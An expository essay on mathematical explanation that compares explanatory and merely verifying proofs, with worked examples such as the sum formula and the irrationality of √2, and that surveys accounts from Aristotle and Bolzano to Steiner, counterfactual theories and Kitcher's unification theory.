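# Mathematical explanation and coincidence, and whether explaining differs from proving

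## Proving that a theorem is true and explaining why

Philosophers of mathematics use "mathematical explanation" to mean showing why a mathematical statement is true, not only that it is true. Most of their discussion concerns proofs. Any correct proof shows that its theorem is true, yet mathematicians often say that one correct proof gives the reason for a theorem while another does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) notes that mathematicians also re-prove theorems nobody doubts and claim that the new proof explains better. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say how explanatory proofs differ from other proofs, but they have not agreed, and a few doubt that there is a difference.

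### Two proofs of one formula

The standard example is a formula for adding up the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2.

For n = 5 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the right side is 5 × 6/2 = 15.

One way to prove the formula for every n is mathematical induction, which shows that all the whole numbers from 1 upward share some property. The prover first shows that 1 has the property, and then that whenever a number k has it, k + 1 has it too. It follows that 2 has the property, then 3, and so on without end. Although "induction" elsewhere means generalizing from examples, mathematical induction is strict deduction, as Lange (2009) notes in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*.

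For the sum formula, the case of 1 is trivial: 1 = 1 × 2/2. Now suppose that the formula holds for some number k, so that the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2. Adding the next number, k + 1, gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is the original formula with k + 1 in place of k. So the formula holds for every n.

The other proof pairs the terms. Write the sum out, and under it write the same sum backwards:

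1 + 2 + ... + (n – 1) + n

n + (n – 1) + ... + 2 + 1

Every column adds up to n + 1. There are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and each row adds up to half of that. The same idea can be shown with a staircase of dots, with one dot in the top row and one more in each row down to n at the bottom. Two such staircases fit together into a rectangle n dots high and n + 1 wide.

The pairing proof shows where each part of the formula comes from. The n is the number of columns, the n + 1 is the total of each column, and the 2 is there because the argument counts the sum twice. The pairing relies on a symmetry in which each step up from the low end of the sum matches a step down from the high end. The induction proof only confirms that the formula carries over from k to k + 1, and one needs to have the formula already to begin. The philosopher Mark Steiner, whose work in the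 1970s opened the modern debate, made this point in a mailing-list message, *Sum of the first n positive integers* (Steiner 1999), where he wrote that one must usually have discovered a theorem before one can prove it by induction.

Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, illustrates the contrast with a new problem, finding the sum of the first n odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2n – 1). Anyone who has understood the pairing proof can solve it by writing the sum backwards underneath, noting that each of the n columns adds up to 2n, and halving the total to get n². A person who has followed only the induction can confirm this answer once someone suggests it, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², but the induction doesn't show them how to find it.

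This is a real advantage, though a skeptic could say that it helps in finding theorems and has nothing to do with explaining them. Philosophers also disagree about whether the induction is explanatory. Lange quotes Hanna, who denies that this proof shows why the formula holds, and Brown, who suspects that it explains better than the picture does.

### Kinds of proof

A proof derives a theorem from accepted premises by valid steps, leaving no possibility that the theorem is false. Both arguments above meet that standard, and they make the formula equally certain.

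A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer program such as Lean can check every step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*, it is a sequence of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a rule of the system. Mathematicians seldom write this way, although most believe that anyone with enough patience could translate an ordinary proof into a formal one. The formal proof can be much longer. In algebra, a group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them, and it contains a neutral element that changes nothing, as adding 0 changes nothing. To prove that a group has only one neutral element, suppose there are two and combine them. Since each leaves the other unchanged, they are the same. This proof takes one line, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the formal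 version at about thirty. The longer version guards against error, but it is hard to find in it any reason why the theorem is true that the single line lacks.

A brute-force proof checks cases one by one without using anything they have in common. For example, a clerk could prove the sum formula for every n up to 100 by doing the additions. This would establish the result beyond doubt, but as a hundred separate facts, without showing whether they are connected.

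An explanatory proof shows why its theorem is true as well as that it is true. Rival philosophical accounts try to replace the word "why" with something more exact, but mathematicians already use the distinction. In a 1979 book, the geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to include a class of valid proofs that establish a result for the real numbers and then transfer it to every number system of a similar kind. He complained, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "they might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it" outside the special case of the real numbers. The philosophers Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubt that any proof explains in a sense beyond giving people the information they happen to want. Brumfiel's complaint does not refute them, since he may simply have been reporting a taste, but it shows that the taste was strong enough to determine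 which proofs he included.

### Why the question is puzzling

Outside mathematics, many explanations name causes. The height of a flagpole, together with the position of the sun, explains the length of its shadow. A surveyor can also calculate the height from the shadow, but people don't think the shadow explains why the pole is so tall. A causal account of explanation handles this case easily, because the pole's height affects the shadow's length but not the other way round.

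Explanations in mathematics cannot cite causes, because numbers do not act on one another and no event made 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 equal 15. Theories of explanation also commonly rely on laws of nature, but these have no obvious place in mathematics either.

The necessity of mathematical truths creates a further difficulty. Part of understanding why a ball broke a window is knowing what a slower ball would have done. But as Gijsbers observes, it makes no sense to ask what the sum 1 + 2 + ... + n would have been with a different symmetry. Neither the symmetry of the series nor its sum could have been different.

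Mathematicians can often derive two theorems from each other. If every derivation explained its conclusion, each theorem would explain the other and, through it, itself. Lange holds that explanation in mathematics must run one way, just as a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. Otherwise so-called explanations "merely display illuminating connections" among mathematical facts. He also anticipates an objection. What counts as a starting point depends on the choice of axioms, and mathematicians can axiomatize the same subject in more than one way. If that choice is arbitrary, the direction of explanation may be arbitrary too. Anyone who believes in explanatory proofs needs to answer this objection without appealing to causes.

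### From Aristotle to Bolzano

Aristotle drew this distinction in *Posterior Analytics*, where he separates demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact" with an example from astronomy. The first argument is that the planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near. This establishes only the fact, because the planets are not near on account of their failing to twinkle. The second argument is that the planets are near, and what is near does not twinkle, so the planets do not twinkle. Both arguments use the same three terms and are equally valid, but only the second gives the reason, because it goes from the cause (nearness) to its effect (not twinkling).

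Aristotle believed that mathematics contains demonstrations of the reasoned fact, which give the *aition* of a result. Older translators rendered this Greek word as "cause", but it covers more than physical causation, and recent translators prefer "explanation". Aristotle also came close to the modern complaint about brute-force proofs. Suppose someone proves separately, for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles, that the angles add up to two right angles. Although these are all the triangles there are, Aristotle denies in the *Posterior Analytics* that this person yet knows the result as a truth about triangles as such.

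Proclus, who wrote a commentary on the first book of Euclid's *Elements* in the fifth century AD, objected to Euclid's own proof of that theorem, Proposition 32 in the book. Euclid extends one side of the triangle beyond a corner and shows that the new outside angle equals the sum of the two opposite inside angles. Since the outside angle and the inside angle next to it make up a straight line, the three inside angles equal two right angles. Proclus accepted every step but denied that the proof gives the cause. On his view, the outside angle is only a sign of the result, because the inside angles have that sum whether or not anyone extends the side, "for it is a triangle even if its side is not extended" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

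The objection applies to more than Euclid's proof. The pairing proof also adds something, a second copy of the sum written backwards, and the sum has the same value whether or not anyone writes the copy. A defender can reply that the copy only makes visible a symmetry already present in the single row, where the first term pairs with the last and the second with the last but one. That seems right, but a defender of Euclid could say much the same about the extended side. Telling a harmless aid from a mere sign requires an account of what the result depends on, which Proclus's remark does not give.

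In 1547 the Italian philosopher Alessandro Piccolomini published a treatise on the certainty of mathematics. According to Celi (2025), in *The vernacular and the rhetoric of science at the Accademia degli Infiammati*, it started the debate over whether mathematics counts as a science. The traditional view was that mathematics owes its certainty to demonstrations of Aristotle's highest kind, those that give causes. Piccolomini answered that mathematical demonstrations are not causal at all, so the certainty must have another source. Pereyra and Gassendi later took his side, citing proofs from Euclid that they argued could not be recast as reasoning from causes. Clavius and Barrow argued that the supposed counterexamples did fit the causal pattern. Whichever side was right, Piccolomini had distinguished a proof's certainty from its ability to give a cause, which the tradition had not done.

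Bernard Bolzano, a priest and professor in Prague, made the most ambitious attempt to say what the reasons for a theorem are, if they are not causes. In *Considerations on Some Objects of Elementary Geometry* (1804), he recalled the story that Thales took the trouble to prove that an isosceles triangle has equal angles at its base, although this is plain to common sense. Bolzano wrote that Thales did not doubt the result but wanted to know why it was true. Six years later, Bolzano distinguished proofs that merely convince, which he called certifications, from proofs that show the reason, which he called groundings. He held that truths stand in an objective order of ground and consequence, whether or not anyone recognizes it, and that a scientific proof should follow that order.

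*The mathematical works of Bernard Bolzano published between 1804 and 1817* (Russ 1981) discusses Bolzano's later example of a thermometer. From the truth that it is warmer in one place than in another, one can infer that the thermometer stands higher there, and vice versa, but only the first truth grounds the second. So grounding differs from deducibility, which can run both ways and can also hold among falsehoods. It also differs from causation, which holds between actual things rather than between truths. Bolzano explained causation in terms of grounding. On his analysis, "A causes B" means that the truth that A exists is part of the ground of the truth that B exists. If he was right, the puzzle about how mathematics can have reasons without causes comes from mistakenly treating causation as the more basic notion.

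The theory had mathematical consequences. If a continuous function, roughly one whose graph has no breaks, is negative at one point and positive at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. A drawing makes this obvious, but Bolzano thought that a general truth about quantities could not have its ground in geometry, which deals only with quantities in space. In 1817 he published a proof that used no geometry, and historians count it among his major results.

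Bolzano never managed to say what grounding is, and was inclined to treat the notion as too simple to define. Russ objects that Bolzano hardly argued that the relation exists, and that it is unclear whether anyone perceives such a connection between truths directly. In a note that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* (2007) reproduces, Bolzano himself wondered whether the order of grounds might be no more than the arrangement that lets one deduce the most truths from the fewest simple premises. That would be a very different theory, because it would explain the order by economy of deduction instead of by a further relation between truths.

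### In the mathematics or in the reader

On Bolzano's main view, the reason for a theorem lies within mathematics itself, and a proof explains the theorem by tracing that reason. Other accounts are based on what a proof does for its readers' understanding. In 1994, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim drew a similar distinction for explanation in general, between "externalist" accounts, which appeal to objective relations of dependence, and "internalist" accounts, which treat explaining as something that happens within a body of beliefs.

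On an account centered on the mathematics, the pairing proof explains because the sum depends on the symmetry of the series, whether or not anyone has noticed. On an account centered on the reader, it explains because people come away understanding the formula, as they show when they can adapt the proof to the odd numbers unaided. The proof is explanatory on both accounts, but the accounts have different implications when two competent mathematicians disagree about whether a proof explains. At least one of them is wrong if explanation lies in the mathematics, but both may be right if it lies in the reader, since the proof may give one of them an understanding that it doesn't give the other.

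Those who look to the mathematics for explanation must say what the relation of dependence is, and they still face Bolzano's difficulty. Those who look to the reader don't have to specify that relation, but they must allow that a theorem's explanation can vary with the reader's training, which fits badly with how mathematicians talk about searching for *the* reason a theorem holds. Few accounts rely entirely on one or the other. Gijsbers begins from what the result varies with, which seems to concern the mathematics alone, but then requires that the reader be able to apply the recipe behind the proof to simple new cases. He concedes that the direction of mathematical explanation is in a sense subjective.

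### Neural networks

The same distinction can arise for a neural network, which is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". It does this by repeated multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and an automatic training procedure adjusts them repeatedly to reduce errors on examples. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights. Once the weights are fixed, so is the output for every input, and a claim about those outputs is a mathematical statement that someone could prove. For example, a person could prove by brute force that a network labels at least 9,700 of a particular 10,000 photographs correctly, by running it on all of them and counting. A claim about every possible photograph would need an argument from the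 weights, since nobody could run the network on them all. Even when counting is easy, the count doesn't show whether the network is responding to the dogs or to the grass they tend to stand on, and so whether there is any reason to expect the same success on unchecked photographs. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore looked for explanations of what networks do, which they treat as a different task from proving claims about their outputs.

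## Explanation as tracing what a result depends on

In 2002 the *American Mathematical Monthly* reported on readers' solutions to a geometry problem. The three medians of a triangle, which join each corner to the middle of the opposite side, cut it into six smaller triangles. Each small triangle has a circumcenter, the center of the circle through its corners, and the problem was to prove that the six circumcenters lie on one circle. As Arana recounts in *Idéaux de preuve*, the readers used coordinates or complex numbers and calculated at length, some with computer algebra. The editors thought the solutions correct but wanted one without coordinates, because it "may shed more light on why the result is true".

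The dependence view makes sense of this request because it holds that a proof explains by tracing the mathematical facts its result depends on. The six centers lie on a circle wherever anyone draws the axes, so a calculation with coordinates includes facts that are irrelevant to the result. The view also treats mathematical explanation much like explanation elsewhere. Causal explanations trace causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reasonable to accept that some proofs trace a comparable relation among mathematical facts.

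One of Mark Steiner's examples makes the best case for such a relation. For small values of x,

1/(1 + x²) = 1 – x² + x⁴ – x⁶ + ...

At x = 1/2 the left side is 0.8, and the running totals on the right (1, 0.75, 0.8125, 0.797, ...) approach it. From x = 1 upward the series no longer converges, although the fraction passes smoothly through 1/2 there. This failure is easy to prove, because the terms stop shrinking. But in a passage that Arana quotes, Steiner held that the real explanation comes from the complex numbers, which include a number i whose square is –1. At x = i the denominator is zero, so the fraction has no value. The complex numbers fill a plane in which i lies one unit from zero, and Cauchy proved that a series of this kind converges in a circular region around zero. The region can't extend past i, so it can't extend past 1 either. The fraction 1/(4 + x²) has no value at 2i,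 and its series converges until x reaches 2. The point where the series fails moves with the point where the fraction has no value, as one would expect if the first depends on the second.

### Steiner's account

Steiner worked out the first modern version of the dependence view in his 1978 paper *Mathematical Explanation*. He began by rejecting several simpler criteria for whether a proof explains. He rejected abstractness because he thought the staircase of dots explains the sum formula better than the pairing proof does, even though it is less abstract. He agreed that the pairing proof explains more than the induction, which is less abstract because it doesn't treat whole sequences as objects. He dismissed visualizability as too subjective, and he denied that a proof explains whenever it could have led someone to discover the theorem.

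Generality was a more serious candidate. The logician Solomon Feferman had written that mathematicians generalize to reach "really satisfactory explanations". Steiner tested this on the theorem that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction a/b of whole numbers squares to 2. The traditional proof starts by assuming that there is such a fraction, written in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and a must be even too because odd numbers have odd squares. It follows that 4 divides a², which makes b² even and therefore b even. But a and b can't both be even if a/b is in lowest terms.

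A proof that Steiner credited to G. H. Hardy covers every whole number n. Suppose a² = nb², again with a/b in lowest terms. Any prime that divides b also divides a², and therefore a, which is impossible because a/b is in lowest terms. No prime divides b, so b is 1 and n is a perfect square. Although this proves far more than the traditional argument, Steiner thought it explains no better, because it relies on the same kind of divisibility calculation.

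His own proposal starts from the old idea that one explains how a thing behaves by deducing the behavior from its essence. In mathematics this idea is hard to apply, because all the mathematical properties of a number are necessary and nothing obvious marks some of them as essential. Steiner therefore replaced the essence with a "characterizing property", one that is "unique to a given entity or structure" within a family of similar ones. An explanatory proof has to meet two conditions:

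- It refers to a characterizing property of something the theorem mentions, and makes it evident that the result depends on that property. If one puts another member of the family in its place, the theorem should collapse.
- When one changes the property and reworks the proof, keeping its main idea, the outcome is a proof of a related theorem. Steiner called this reworking "deformation".

The second condition avoids the difficulty about necessity. The number 2 could not have been different, but one can replace it with 3 and see what happens to the theorem. Comparing neighboring theorems shows which feature the result varies with, much as changing one factor at a time does in an experiment.

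### Counting factors

Steiner preferred a proof of the irrationality of √2 that relies on counting prime factors, and he credited it to the logician Georg Kreisel. By the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. The factorization of 12, 2 × 2 × 3, contains two 2s, and that of its square, 144, contains four. Squaring a number always doubles its count of 2s, so every square contains an even number of them (possibly none).

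Now suppose that a² = 2b². The left side contains an even number of 2s. On the right, b² also contains an even number, and the 2 in front adds one more, so the total is odd. No number can contain both an even and an odd number of 2s, so no fraction a/b has a square equal to 2. Some fractions come very close. For 99/70, a² is 9,801 and 2b² is 9,800. But 9,800 = 2³ × 5² × 7² contains three 2s, so it cannot be a square.

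Varying the prime gives the related theorems that Steiner's second condition calls for:

- For √3, suppose a² = 3b² and count 3s. The left side has an even number and the right side an odd number.
- For √5, suppose a² = 5b² and count 5s, with the same result.
- For √7, suppose a² = 7b² and count 7s, again with the same result.

The argument fails for 4, as it should, since √4 is a whole number. The 4 in a² = 4b² adds two 2s, so both sides have an even number of 2s and no contradiction follows. For 12 = 2² × 3, counting 2s gives no contradiction, but counting 3s does. In general, √n is irrational unless every prime occurs an even number of times in n, that is, unless n is a perfect square. The same idea works for cube roots, since cubing triples each count and a³ = 2b³ would need a multiple of three to equal a multiple of three plus one.

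The characterizing property here is a number's list of prime factors, which no other number shares, and Steiner's account fits the case well. A critic can reply that the traditional proof also adapts to 3, 5 and 7, though it takes longer because one has to check for each new prime that if it divides a² it divides a. Counting factors avoids these checks by citing the fundamental theorem, but the usual proof of that theorem relies on a very similar fact about primes. Similar checking may therefore still be needed, only inside the proof of the theorem. Steiner could answer that the result depends precisely on unique factorization. That seems fair, but his conditions don't specify how much a proof may take from a cited theorem and still count as the explanation.

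### Kummer's test

The theorem about √2 concerns a particular number with its own properties. It is less clear what a characterizing property would be for the many theorems that concern all functions or all sequences of some kind. Michael Resnik and David Kushner, who think that whether a proof explains depends on context, raised this problem in 1987 using Bolzano's theorem that a continuous function going from negative to positive must equal zero somewhere in between. The standard modern proof shows what each assumption contributes, and they found it hard to see how anyone could follow it and still ask why the theorem is true. But the proof doesn't single out a particular function, and they saw no way to deform it.

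Hafner and Mancosu (2005), in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, thought this objection was weak because it relied on the philosophers' own sense of what counts as an explanation. They looked for a proof that a mathematician had put forward to explain something other mathematicians found puzzling, and found one in Alfred Pringsheim's 1916 lectures on infinite series.

A series of positive terms a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... converges if its running totals approach a finite limit. The totals of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... approach 1, while those of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grow without bound, so this second series diverges. Many tests for convergence compare a new series with one that is already known to converge. If cₙ stands for the terms of the known series, and Cₙ for 1/cₙ, then the new series converges as long as the quantity

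Cₙ × aₙ/aₙ₊₁ – Cₙ₊₁

is never negative from some point on. In 1835 Ernst Kummer published a test in which any positive numbers Bₙ may replace the Cₙ, provided that the quantity approaches a limit above zero. This is strange, because the Cₙ carry information from a convergent series and arbitrary numbers carry none. One can even set every Bₙ equal to 1, although 1 + 1 + 1 + ... plainly diverges.

Otto Stolz found a very short proof in 1885. If the quantity approaches a limit above zero, it eventually stays above some positive number r. Multiplying through by aₙ₊₁ gives

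Bₙaₙ – Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁ ≥ r × aₙ₊₁.

Adding these inequalities from some starting point m cancels nearly everything on the left and leaves at most Bₘaₘ. The later terms of the series therefore add up to at most Bₘaₘ/r, so the series converges, because its terms are positive and its partial sums are bounded. Pringsheim accepted that this proves the test correct, but wanted to know why arbitrary numbers can replace the Cₙ.

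His own proof considers the series with terms 1/Bₙ, which must either converge or diverge. If it converges, the Bₙ are numbers of the same kind as the Cₙ and the older test applies directly. If it diverges, Pringsheim shows how to construct from the Bₙ a second sequence that comes from a convergent series and passes the older test. For example, suppose every Bₙ is 1 and each term of the new series is at least twice the next, so that the quantity is always at least 1. The construction then gives Cₙ = 2ⁿ, which comes from the convergent series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + .... The older test requires only that 2ⁿ × aₙ/aₙ₊₁ – 2ⁿ⁺¹ not be negative, which means that each term must be at least twice the next. So although the 1s seem uninformative, using them amounts to comparing the new series with a convergent one. Pringsheim wrote that his proof gives "the true reason" why arbitrary numbers can replace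 the Cₙ.

The proof fails Steiner's first condition. No property can characterize an arbitrary sequence, because a sequence singled out by a property is no longer arbitrary. Pringsheim uses the fact that the series of 1/Bₙ either converges or diverges, but this is true of every positive sequence, just as every whole number is even or odd.

A defender could say that the property characterizes the whole set of positive sequences. Hafner and Mancosu reply that this defense would also admit a proof that Steiner rejected. Steiner held that the induction proof of the sum formula doesn't explain it, because induction characterizes the set of all whole numbers, which the theorem doesn't mention. If the set that a theorem ranges over now counts as mentioned, the induction proof meets his first condition. It also meets the second, because one can vary the induction. Starting from 2 and going up in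 steps of 2, for instance, proves that 2 + 4 + ... + e = e(e + 2)/4. So the account must either reject Pringsheim's proof or accept the induction proof. The defense is also flawed because Kummer's test still works when a finite number of the Bₙ are negative, so the result doesn't depend on all of them being positive.

The force of this counterexample depends partly on whether Pringsheim was right about his proof. Konrad Knopp, quoted in the same paper, seems to have disagreed with him, writing in 1928 that it was Stolz's short proof that first made the test "fully intelligible". But Stolz's proof also treats the Bₙ as arbitrary, so Steiner's account has the same trouble whichever of the two proofs explains. Molinini (2012) adds a second case from practice, Euler's 1750 proof of his theorem on rotating bodies. Euler regarded the proof as explanatory, and Molinini argues that Steiner's account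 cannot explain why. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, reports that Steiner's theory "is no longer popular". Hafner and Mancosu hold that there are several different kinds of mathematical explanation, and Arana considers this the most reasonable position so far.

### Explaining with pairs of proofs

In *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (2002), Weber and Verhoeven had already tried to repair Steiner's account after Resnik and Kushner's criticism. They observed that a reader can tell that a proof meets the second condition only by thinking of another proof to compare it with. They concluded that proofs explain only in pairs, and that a pair explains a contrast, namely why the objects in one class have a certain property while those in another class have a different one. The two proofs must use the same rules of inference and general premises, and each must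 add the defining property of its class.

Their example begins with the law of cosines, which holds for every triangle with sides a, b and c, where C is the angle between a and b:

c² = a² + b² – 2ab × cos C.

In a right-angled triangle, C is 90° and its cosine is 0, so the last term vanishes and leaves Pythagoras's theorem, c² = a² + b². In an obtuse triangle, C is between 90° and 180° and its cosine is negative, so c² is greater than a² + b². The two derivations explain why the areas balance in one kind of triangle and not in the other. Weber and Verhoeven give a second pair of proofs, which compare the areas of similar triangles. That pair explains the same contrast, but a pair made of one proof from each does not. They also consider why a class of objects has some property but lacks a stronger one. Equations such as x² + 1 = 0, for example, always have complex solutions but not always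 real ones. For such questions, the second proof in the pair can be a counterexample to the stronger claim.

This version replaces Steiner's vague "deformation" with something one can check, and it suits the square roots, where the contrast between √2 and √4 was part of what made the proof illuminating. But it has the odd consequence that Pythagoras's theorem would have no explanation until someone thought about triangles without a right angle. It also doesn't obviously help with Kummer's test, where the puzzle was why the test needs no restriction on the Bₙ. This doesn't look like a contrast between two classes of sequence. Weber and Verhoeven call their theory "far from complete".

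### Requiring simpler premises

Reverse mathematics is an exact method for finding out which axioms a theorem needs. Logicians start from a weak set of axioms and add a stronger axiom that suffices to prove the theorem. Then they try to prove that axiom from the theorem, using only the weak set. If they succeed, the theorem needs exactly the strength that the added axiom provides. For example, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which says that every bounded infinite sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges, is equivalent in this way to an axiom about which sets of whole numbers exist. Arana tentatively suggests that such results reveal a theorem's cause in Aristotle's sense. But if the axiom and the theorem each imply the other, their equivalence doesn't show which explains the other.

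Accounts based on grounding, Bolzano's relation between a truth and its reasons, are meant to supply the missing direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Francesca Poggiolesi writes proofs out in a logical system and counts a proof as explanatory only if conceptual complexity increases from the assumptions to the theorem. For example, "even" means "twice some whole number", so the statement that 6 = 2 × 3 uses simpler concepts than the statement that 6 is even. On this account, the first can explain the second but not the reverse, although each follows from the other by elementary arithmetic.

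This gives mathematics something like the asymmetry between the flagpole and its shadow without appealing to causes. It also makes the direction of explanation depend on how mathematicians define their concepts. They can often choose between equivalent definitions, just as they can choose between sets of axioms, so the direction may still be arbitrary.

The series for 1/(1 + x²) looks like a harder problem, because premises about complex numbers explain a fact about real numbers, and complex numbers seem to be the more complicated notion. Christopher Pincock's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is nearly the opposite of Poggiolesi's. It counts a proof as explanatory when the proof brings in more abstract things than the theorem is about. Patrick Ryan supports a similar conclusion in *Szemerédi's theorem* (2023), using proofs of a deep result in number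 theory. Mathematicians call a proof "pure" if it uses only notions close to those in the theorem, and Ryan argues that in contemporary mathematics explanatory power goes with impurity.

The editors of the *Monthly* expected purity and explanation to go together. Martinot and Poggiolesi (2025) tested this in *Purity and explanation* by applying the best-known models of explanation to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is famous for its purity, and the best-known models of purity to a proof of Pythagoras's theorem that people regard as explanatory. They found that most contemporary approaches depart from the tradition, going back to Aristotle, of closely connecting the two. So philosophers who agree that a proof explains by tracing dependence still disagree about where to look for that dependence. D'Alessandro (2020) goes further in *Viewing-as explanations and ontic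 dependence* and argues that a whole family of mathematical explanations involves no dependence relation.

### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

Another group of accounts borrows from theories of causation the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. On the counterfactual account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, one mathematical fact F explains another fact G if the following conditions hold:

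- If F were false, G would be false too.
- The reverse does not hold, so F might still be true even if G were false.

The second condition is meant to ensure that explanation runs in only one direction. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley developed a version of this account and in 2020 applied it to a real explanatory proof.

Defenders of the counterfactual account have to say how anyone can evaluate an impossible supposition. On David Lewis's standard theory, a conditional is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) that are most like the actual world among those where the supposition is true. But there is no possible world in which 13 isn't prime, so every conditional that begins "if 13 were not prime" counts as true, including pairs with contradictory conclusions. Defenders therefore add impossible worlds, in which some necessary truths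 are false.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley illustrated the procedure with cicadas. Some species emerge only every 13 or 17 years, and one explanation is that cycles with a prime number of years coincide less often with the cycles of predators and competitors. To test whether the primeness of 13 matters, they supposed a change in arithmetic just large enough to give 13 another factor, adjusted the features of the natural world that correspond to this bit of arithmetic, and worked out what would follow. A 13-year cycle would then give the cicadas no advantage and they would not have evolved it, so by this test the primeness of 13 makes a difference.

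Pure mathematics has nothing like the cicadas to vary, and it is hard to decide how large the change should be. Take the proof about √2, and suppose that 2 contained two factors of 2, as 4 does. Both sides of a² = 2b² would then have an even number of factors of 2, and the contradiction would disappear, as a defender of this account wants. But if 2 = 2 × 2, then dividing by 2 gives 1 = 2, and it follows that every number equals every other. The defender has to stop drawing consequences before that point, and it is hard to see how to decide where to stop without already having some idea of what the irrationality of √2 depends on.

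Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether one can meaningfully vary the starting point of a mathematical explanation, and how anyone could know what happens in an impossible world. *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations of this kind face three problems that ordinary counterfactual explanations do not.

Marc Lange raises the opposite objection. He thinks too many conditionals about false mathematics are true, and for substantial reasons, so the truth of one is little evidence of what explains what. For example, if the sum formula had failed for n = 5, it would also have failed for n = 6, because the second sum is the first plus 6. The reverse seems equally true. When two facts are this easy to derive from each other, the conditionals are likely to hold in both directions, and by the account neither fact then explains the other. Kasirzadeh and Lange both add that,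 in mathematics, being able to say what would have happened if things had been different does not go along with explanatory power.

One way to avoid impossible worlds is to represent F and G as variables that take the value 1 for true and 0 for false. The model takes F as given and computes G from it, so switching F to 0 can change G, but changing G does not change F. The dependence has a clear direction only because whoever built the model decided in advance which variable to compute from the other. Gijsbers, who uses models of this sort, accepts this and locates the asymmetry in mathematical practice. Alexander Reutlinger and colleagues defend the counterfactual approach because it could provide a single theory of causal and mathematical explanation.

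Baron came to think that the conditionals are not enough, at least where mathematics explains something in the physical world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with 81 stamps can arrange them in a 9 by 9 square, and couldn't have done so if 9 × 9 had not been 81. The conditional passes the test, yet the arithmetic seems to be only a way of keeping track of the stamps. Baron's later account therefore also requires the explanation to follow a general pattern of argument, one that belongs to the set of patterns that best unifies everything we accept.

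## Explanation as unifying many results

The idea that explanations follow the patterns that best unify what people accept goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who built a theory on it. On this unification view, a proof explains its theorem by belonging to the set of derivations that yields the most results from the fewest patterns. On the dependence view, dependence between facts comes first, and proofs explain by tracing it. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), doesn't deny that some facts depend on others, but he holds that people come to see one fact as depending on another because their best-organized derivations run in that direction. Bolzano similarly wondered whether his order of grounds was only the most economical arrangement of truths.

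### The explanatory store

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of facts people must accept without explanation. Kitcher thought this nearly right, but he put more weight on seeing that the same way of reasoning works in situations that had looked different. He therefore counted patterns of reasoning instead of the premises that Friedman's idea suggests counting.

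Kitcher starts from K, the set of statements that a scientific community accepts at a given time. A systematization of K is any set of valid derivations of some members of K from others. K usually has many systematizations, and Kitcher calls the best one the explanatory store, or E(K). For people who accept K, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to E(K).

To rank systematizations, Kitcher needs an exact notion of an argument pattern, and he gives it three parts:

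- a schematic argument, which is a sequence of sentences with letters in place of some of the terms
- filling instructions, which specify what may replace each letter
- a classification, which specifies which sentences are premises and how the others follow

The pairing proof of the sum formula, for example, follows this schematic argument:

1. The sum has n terms, of which the first is F and the last is L.
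2. With the sum written backwards underneath, every column adds up to F + L.
3. The two rows together add up to n(F + L).
4. The sum is n(F + L)/2.

The filling instructions require F and L to be the ends of a sequence that goes up in equal steps. According to the classification, line 1 is a premise, line 2 follows from it because the steps are equal, and the rest is arithmetic.

A systematization has more unifying power the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it uses, and the stricter those patterns are. Without the strictness requirement, "some premises, therefore a conclusion" would be a single pattern that covers every argument. Kitcher also requires completeness: anyone who uses a pattern must accept every derivation from K that fits it. If someone explains the path of Mars with a pattern, they must also count a derivation of Venus's path that fits the same pattern as an explanation.

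### Comparing two systematizations

Suppose that a small community of mathematicians wants to systematize three formulas:

- The first n whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2.
- The first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1).
- The first n odd numbers add up to n².

One member derives all three formulas by pairing. A colleague uses pairing for the whole numbers and the even numbers but dots for the odd numbers. A single dot is a square of side 1. Adding an L-shaped border of 3 dots makes a square of side 2, adding a border of 5 makes a square of side 3, and so on. Both systematizations yield the same formulas, but the colleague's uses two patterns instead of one, so Kitcher's criteria favor pairing alone. For this community the dots explain nothing, although they seem to show very directly why the total is a square.

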